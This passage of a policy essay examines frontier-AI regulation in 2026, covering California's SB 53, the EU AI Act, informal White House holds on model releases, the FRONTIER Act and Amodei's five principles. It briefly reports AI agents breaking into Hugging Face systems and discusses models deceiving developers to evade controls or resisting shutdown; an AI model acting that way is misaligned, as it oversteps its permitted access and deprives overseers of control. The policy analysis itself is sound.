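SB 53 faced its first public test in February 2026, when the Midas Project accused OpenAI of violating it by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without certain safeguards. Before SB 53, such a release would at most have been a broken promise. OpenAI said it was "confident in our compliance" (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). It added that its tests and internal experts had not found the long-term independence that would require the safeguards under its reading of its framework. The Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and the accusation remains unproven.

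SB 53 excuses a false statement if the company made it in good faith and on reasonable grounds, but the section requiring a company to follow its own framework has no such exception. In this dispute, OpenAI's belief that it was complying would therefore not settle whether it had broken the law. A court would still have to decide what the framework required, because OpenAI had worded it ambiguously.

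The law also has gaps in the events and models it covers. OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face may not have been a critical safety incident, because loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. It might have qualified if the models had deceived OpenAI to get around its controls in a way that materially increased catastrophic risk. The computing threshold may also exclude important models. Kaplan disclosed that Anthropic trained most of its 2026 Claude models with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, which suggests that the company could have released many of them without the risk summary. From January 2027, a state agency must recommend each year whether to change the definition.

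States have also used older laws against OpenAI. In August, a group of state attorneys general (2026) told the company that it might have broken consumer-protection and data-privacy laws, and asked it to preserve its records. California subpoenaed OpenAI for information about its cybersecurity incidents (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). OpenAI said it looked forward to providing the information and had already strengthened its safeguards (CBS News, *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*).

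California sued OpenAI on 16 November. The state accuses the company of creating a public nuisance and of unfair or fraudulent business practices, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). It argues that the break-in was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous. Florida went further and asked a court to stop OpenAI's work on frontier models unless outsiders oversee it, according to Tom's Hardware's *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks*. Such lawsuits can cover conduct that SB 53 does not, but they usually come after the damage is done.

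### Duties with outside checks

The European Union's AI Act imposes legal duties on companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU, wherever they are based. The strictest rules apply to models that pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Developers of these models must test them, reduce the risks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents.

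The European Commission can demand information, run its own evaluations of a model and order a company to restrict or withdraw the model. It can fine a company up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It has had the power to impose these fines only since August 2026, so it has had little time to use it.

A voluntary code of practice explains how companies can comply. Signatories to its safety chapter promise to bring in independent evaluators, with some exceptions, such as when they can't find qualified ones. They also promise to go ahead with a model only if they judge its risks acceptable, and to explain that judgement to the Commission, which can question it.

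Meta refused to sign the code in July 2025, arguing that it created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Companies that don't sign the code are still bound by the Act and have to show in some other way that they comply. By contrast, a company can avoid the White House accord's commitments by not joining.

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 resemble California's law. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* describes all three as transparency laws that Anthropic helped to pass. RAISE gives large developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, while California gives them 15 days. RAISE takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026), so New York can't enforce it yet.

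The maximum fines vary widely. Anthropic's annualised revenue had reached $44 billion by May 2026 (Mowshowitz, *AI #167*), or about $5 million an hour. The table includes the FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US House of Representatives.

| Rule | Maximum fine | Time the company needs to earn it |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | $1 million per violation | 12 minutes |
| RAISE Act | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 12 minutes, then 36 minutes |
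| FRONTIER Act (proposed) | $1 million per violation per day | 12 minutes for each day |
| FRONTIER Act, for defying an emergency order (proposed) | $10 million per violation per day | 2 hours for each day |
| EU AI Act | 3% of annual turnover | 11 days |

A California fine would do little to deter such a company if an early release brought in even one extra day of sales. Bad publicity or a customer's lawsuit might cost it much more.

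### Holding back a model

Even without a law written for the purpose, the US government has also stopped companies from releasing models. Mowshowitz reports that in May 2026 the White House vetoed a plan to give more organisations access to Mythos. On 2 June Anthropic announced access for about 150 more organisations, according to Faegre Drinker's *Artificial Intelligence Briefing* (2026). Later that month the government forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. The suspension covered Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

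Before the end of June, the White House told OpenAI not to release GPT-5.6 to the public yet. In *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment*, Hashim cites reports that two White House offices made the decision because of the model's hacking ability, the same reason the government had blocked Fable. Sam Altman told OpenAI's staff that officials would be "approving access customer by customer" during a preview. He hoped for a general release a couple of weeks later.

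No statute defined which models this system covered, what a company had to prove or what would happen if it refused. Officials decided case by case. Mowshowitz thought the vetoes were probably illegal. Legion, a legal technology start-up that relied on Anthropic's models, sued the government over the suspension, calling the harm to its business "existential".

The informal system's great strength was speed. Within a month, it held back finished models at two leading developers, regardless of what their own frameworks allowed. Neither SB 53 nor the AI Act is known to have done this. The informal system also reduced the competitive disadvantage of caution, since OpenAI couldn't take full advantage of Anthropic's suspension by releasing a similar model.

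A company can't rely on protection that depends on officials' goodwill. The Trump administration banned Anthropic from the Pentagon in February. In June, according to Hashim, Tom Brown, one of the company's founders, replaced Amodei in White House meetings because officials reportedly found Amodei "too difficult to talk to". Nothing shows that personal relations decided when Fable could return, but without published standards, outsiders couldn't rule it out, and a careful company might lose to a careless one with better connections.

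Hashim considered the system chaotic but preferred it to no action. Altman said it was not OpenAI's "preferred long term model". GPT-5.6 was reportedly delayed partly to give the government time to finish its own testing framework.

### Proposals for a federal law

Amodei's essay of 30 November would give the government this power by statute, along with others. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) sets out his five principles:

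1. Developers assess the risks when they begin training a new frontier model, begin using it internally and release it, and they disclose serious incidents.
2. A government agency or an approved third party tests and audits the models, and the authorities can block those that pose an unacceptable risk.
3. Developers admit embedded evaluators.
4. Developers wait about 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next one, and an agency can extend the wait.
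5. Models that reach a given level of ability must meet matching safety and security standards, or the authorities can stop their training or use.

The FRONTIER Act, from the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, is less strict than the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes the FRONTIER Act in detail. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) summarises both bills.

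| | Amodei's principles | FRONTIER Act | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main duty | Assess risks from training onwards | Publish a framework, follow it and report risks | Pause advanced development until federal safeguards exist |
| Who checks | An agency, approved third parties and embedded evaluators | Annual auditors, plus licensed verifiers at the largest companies | A new federal agency |
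| When a model must stop | If its risk is unacceptable or its safeguards are too weak | If the Commerce Secretary finds an imminent catastrophic risk | If it counts as superintelligence |
| AI that improves AI | A wait of about 60 to 90 days | No waiting period | One criterion for superintelligence is the ability to accelerate AI research |
| Status in early December 2026 | An outline, not a bill | Introduced in the House on 23 July | Introduced in both chambers in September |

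LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists no action since the House sent the bill to two committees on the day it arrived. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that 11 AI bills had cleared committee by 17 September, but none had reached the House floor. Bills that haven't passed lapse when the current Congress ends in early January, and their sponsors must start again.

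Democrats will then control both chambers (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*). But Trump, who opposes slowing AI down, can veto bills they pass. The FRONTIER Act therefore seems more likely than the ban to become law, because it has sponsors from both parties. Crowell & Moring counted 11 co-sponsors in November.

The FRONTIER Act sets a high threshold for its strongest power. The power applies only to a present or impending catastrophic risk, which the bill defines as a single incident with at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage. The Secretary can issue a provisional order for up to 45 days, then a final order for 90 days that he can renew only with new evidence. The developer can demand a hearing at which the Secretary must justify the order. The bill would also bar other federal officials from restricting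 a model because of such a risk. It would replace the informal controls of June with a process that is more predictable but probably harder to use before the evidence is clear.

According to Crowell & Moring, the ban's criteria for superintelligence include the ability to speed up AI research, enter secured systems without permission, and keep running when a person tries to shut it down. Existing models speed up research, and some have broken into secured systems. If meeting one criterion were enough, the ban would cover models in use now. If a model had to meet all of them, the ban might apply only once the model was already hard to stop.

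Amodei's waiting period avoids the need to judge each model's danger. It would also remove the competitive disadvantage that Anthropic accepts with its own 14-day wait, at least within the United States. By the method in the earlier section, a company that waits 90 days loses nine days' worth of research if the new model would make research 10% faster, and 90 days' worth if it would double the speed.

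The rule would matter most if AI could build its own successor within days. Waits of 60 to 90 days would then limit a company to between four and six generations a year, but research could still speed up greatly. If each generation doubled the speed of research, four generations would multiply it by 16 and six by 64. Common Dreams quotes a similar criticism from Andrew Yoon of the non-profit CivAI, who says nothing Amodei proposes would stop AI progress from "dramatically accelerating". The agency's power to extend the wait is therefore essential. The rule also needs a precise definition of a much more capable model, because a company could otherwise split one large advance into several small ones.

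### Companies that help write the rules

Anthropic supported SB 53, while industry groups such as the Chamber of Progress opposed it, according to a California State Assembly analysis. Critics of safety standards say they protect the leading companies, and Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the video company Argil, makes the same charge against Amodei's proposed law, as quoted in Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

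The thresholds partly address this objection. SB 53 puts most of its duties on companies with revenue above $500 million. The FRONTIER Act would require ongoing outside assessment only of companies with revenue above $5 billion that have spent at least $10 billion on AI development in three years. These rules burden leading companies more than newcomers. But a laboratory that spends billions and sells little would escape many of the duties, even though it could build a dangerous model for internal use.

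Anthropic's lobbying is better evidence for the critics. CNA reports that in October the company's representatives showed lawmakers a draft bill under which the government could block a model only if it posed an imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge for an order to block it. The draft would also override some state laws. Amodei's November principles go much further, including power to act on an "unacceptable" risk and a waiting period.

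Charlie Bullock, a legal researcher at LawAI, called the October draft "pretty reasonable" when it became public, though weaker than the FRONTIER Act. He was much harsher after Amodei's essay, writing that Anthropic had used its power to support only one federal bill, which contained none of the essay's good ideas, and predicting that it would keep opposing strong laws. Amodei has promised to make his five principles one of his top priorities. As a test, Bullock suggests that someone write them into a bill and that Anthropic say publicly whether it supports the bill.

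### Federal and state law

The dispute over preemption is about whether a federal law should stop states from making their own AI laws. Developers would then have one set of rules instead of dozens, and states could no longer attract companies by promising not to regulate them. But preemption without a strong federal law would leave developers without effective regulation. Amodei, quoted by Mowshowitz, recalls that supporters of preemption tried in 2025 to block state rules without passing any federal ones. Trump also signed an executive order that year against state AI safety laws. The California Attorney General's Office says it has opposed three federal attempts to stop states from regulating AI.

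In October 2025, Dean Ball and Anton Leicht proposed that safety advocates accept broad preemption of state laws in return for federal rules on frontier AI. They feared that child safety and jobs would soon crowd out concern about catastrophic risks. Transformer's *A deal not worth making* replied that advocates had no need to give up so much, since supporters of a ban on state laws had failed to get even 50 votes in the Senate. It recommended preempting state law only on the topics that the federal law covered.

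The FRONTIER Act roughly follows that advice. It would stop states from imposing new duties on developers about catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. Its sponsors name the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. States could still protect children and enforce general laws, and their attorneys general could help enforce the federal act.

Anthropic has changed its position on whether federal law should preempt state AI laws. In June, its *Policy on the AI Exponential* opposed preemption unless Congress passed a law at least as strong as Anthropic's own proposal. Its October draft would have overridden some state laws, and in November Amodei wrote that a federal law should mainly set a minimum that states could exceed. Events seem to best support the November position, since states have passed the frontier safety laws and sued over the Hugging Face break-in,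 while Congress has yet to pass a comparable law.

### Officials without expertise

A regulator may know much less about a model than the company that made it. Amodei himself notes that officials often lack the information to weigh complicated trade-offs. After seeing demonstrations of Mythos, Andrew Garbarino, who chairs the House Homeland Security Committee, wanted Congress to act but admitted that "we don't know what the answer is". Pay makes this gap in knowledge hard to close. Celia Ford, in the same newsletter as Hashim, notes that American professors of economics, philosophy and political science typically earn $80,000 to $124,000. Anthropic pays an entry-level research economist nearly three times as much.

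Amodei compares frontier models to aircraft, which an expert agency must approve before they carry passengers. He would also let the government license private organisations to do the testing. The FRONTIER Act would use licensed private verifiers for the largest companies. They could see unredacted records at any time and would have 72 hours to report an imminent catastrophic risk. Congress would receive a yearly report on whether the verifiers were independent of the industry. Using private organisations would ease the shortage of experts, but the companies would still hire their own verifiers.

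Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project doubt that better staff would be enough. They argue that neither scientists nor regulators can reliably tell how dangerous a model will become, so official approval could amount to "safety-washing". If they are right, rules that apply to every powerful model, such as a waiting period or a limit on computing power, are more trustworthy than case-by-case approval. Although such rules also stop some harmless work, checking whether 60 days have passed takes much less expertise than deciding whether a model would deceive its makers.

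### China and the limits of national law

Governments can regulate foreign developers that want to sell to their citizens. The EU's AI Act does this, and a Chinese company that ignored it could lose European customers. However, European and American governments cannot easily regulate how that company trains or uses a model in China. Rules about training and internal use are therefore the hardest to apply abroad, although much of the danger arises at those stages.

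A strict American law could thus give the United States the same problem as a company that adopts high standards alone. The law would slow American developers, and Chinese developers could catch up. If each new model doubled the speed of research, two to four waits of 90 days could use up an American lead of six to 12 months, assuming that Chinese developers advanced just as quickly and did not wait. If each model sped up research by 10%, as in the earlier example, the same waits would reduce the lead by only 18 to 36 days.

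The comparison between a company and a country also has limits, because an American law would bind Anthropic, OpenAI and Google at once, and they are each other's closest rivals. In Gan's model, a limit on all three leading laboratories reduced the risk far more than restraint by one. The model doesn't include a foreign competitor, but it suggests that a national rule would remove much of the pressure to race.

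A government can also slow a rival country, which a company can't. According to Mowshowitz, Amodei supports three measures in Congress to tighten controls on chips. Crowell & Moring thinks Congress may restrict chip exports before its new members take office. Such controls could preserve the American lead while a safety law used up part of it. They could also make China less willing to cooperate, since it might see the safety law and the chip controls as one plan to keep it behind.

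Mowshowitz reported in May that the U.S. and Chinese governments were discussing restrictions on access to powerful models. After Trump met President Xi Jinping in September, the two governments agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents and on what Washington calls a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). They planned another exchange by November. China's statement used the name "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026).

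If AI agents from one country attacked computers in another, officials could use an incident channel to explain that nobody had ordered the attack. On 7 October, Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, proposed a secure line to China for such cases and compared it to the Cold War "red phone", according to MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*.

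The September agreement doesn't set a common limit on AI development. To enforce one, each government would have to be able to check the other's laboratories, and no higher authority could punish a breach. An American law could still help, because the United States could more easily propose a shared rule that it already enforced at home. Waiting for China before passing one would repeat the argument that a careful company must wait for its rivals, and governments are even less likely than companies to agree quickly.

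### Whether a legal minimum lowers the best company's standard

A company may treat a legal minimum as the most anyone can expect of it. SB 53 also gives companies a legal reason to promise fewer safeguards, because it penalises them for breaking their own frameworks. A company might break the law if it promised ten safeguards and delivered nine, but not if it promised only five and delivered them all.

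Anthropic's conduct gives some support to this worry. Mowshowitz describes its compliance framework as, in effect, the document for the law and its Responsible Scaling Policy as the one "for real". Separating the two may let the company keep more ambitious goals in the policy without risking a fine each time it falls short, but it may also make those goals harder for California to enforce.

Less than two months after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. The timing alone doesn't show that the law caused the change, and the company gave other reasons. The law also hasn't stopped the leading companies from choosing to do more than it requires. After it took effect, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to admit embedded evaluators, which the law didn't require, and Anthropic later delayed its next pretraining run.

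Liability can push companies to do more than regulations require. Amodei argues that a company that obeys every AI regulation should still pay for harm it causes by failing to take reasonable care. In negligence cases, courts often consider what others in the same industry do. If one developer isolates its test machines properly and another doesn't, a victim can use the first company's practice to help show that the second was careless. Good voluntary conduct would then raise the legal standard of care for everyone. Crowell & Moring describes two bills that would let people sue when AI agents break into computer systems.

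Liability alone isn't enough, because no company could pay for the worst catastrophes it might cause. Lawmakers can also reduce the temptation to promise little by setting the minimum content of every framework, as the FRONTIER Act would have the Commerce Department do within 180 days. A company would then gain nothing by promising less than that minimum, though it could still hesitate to promise more.
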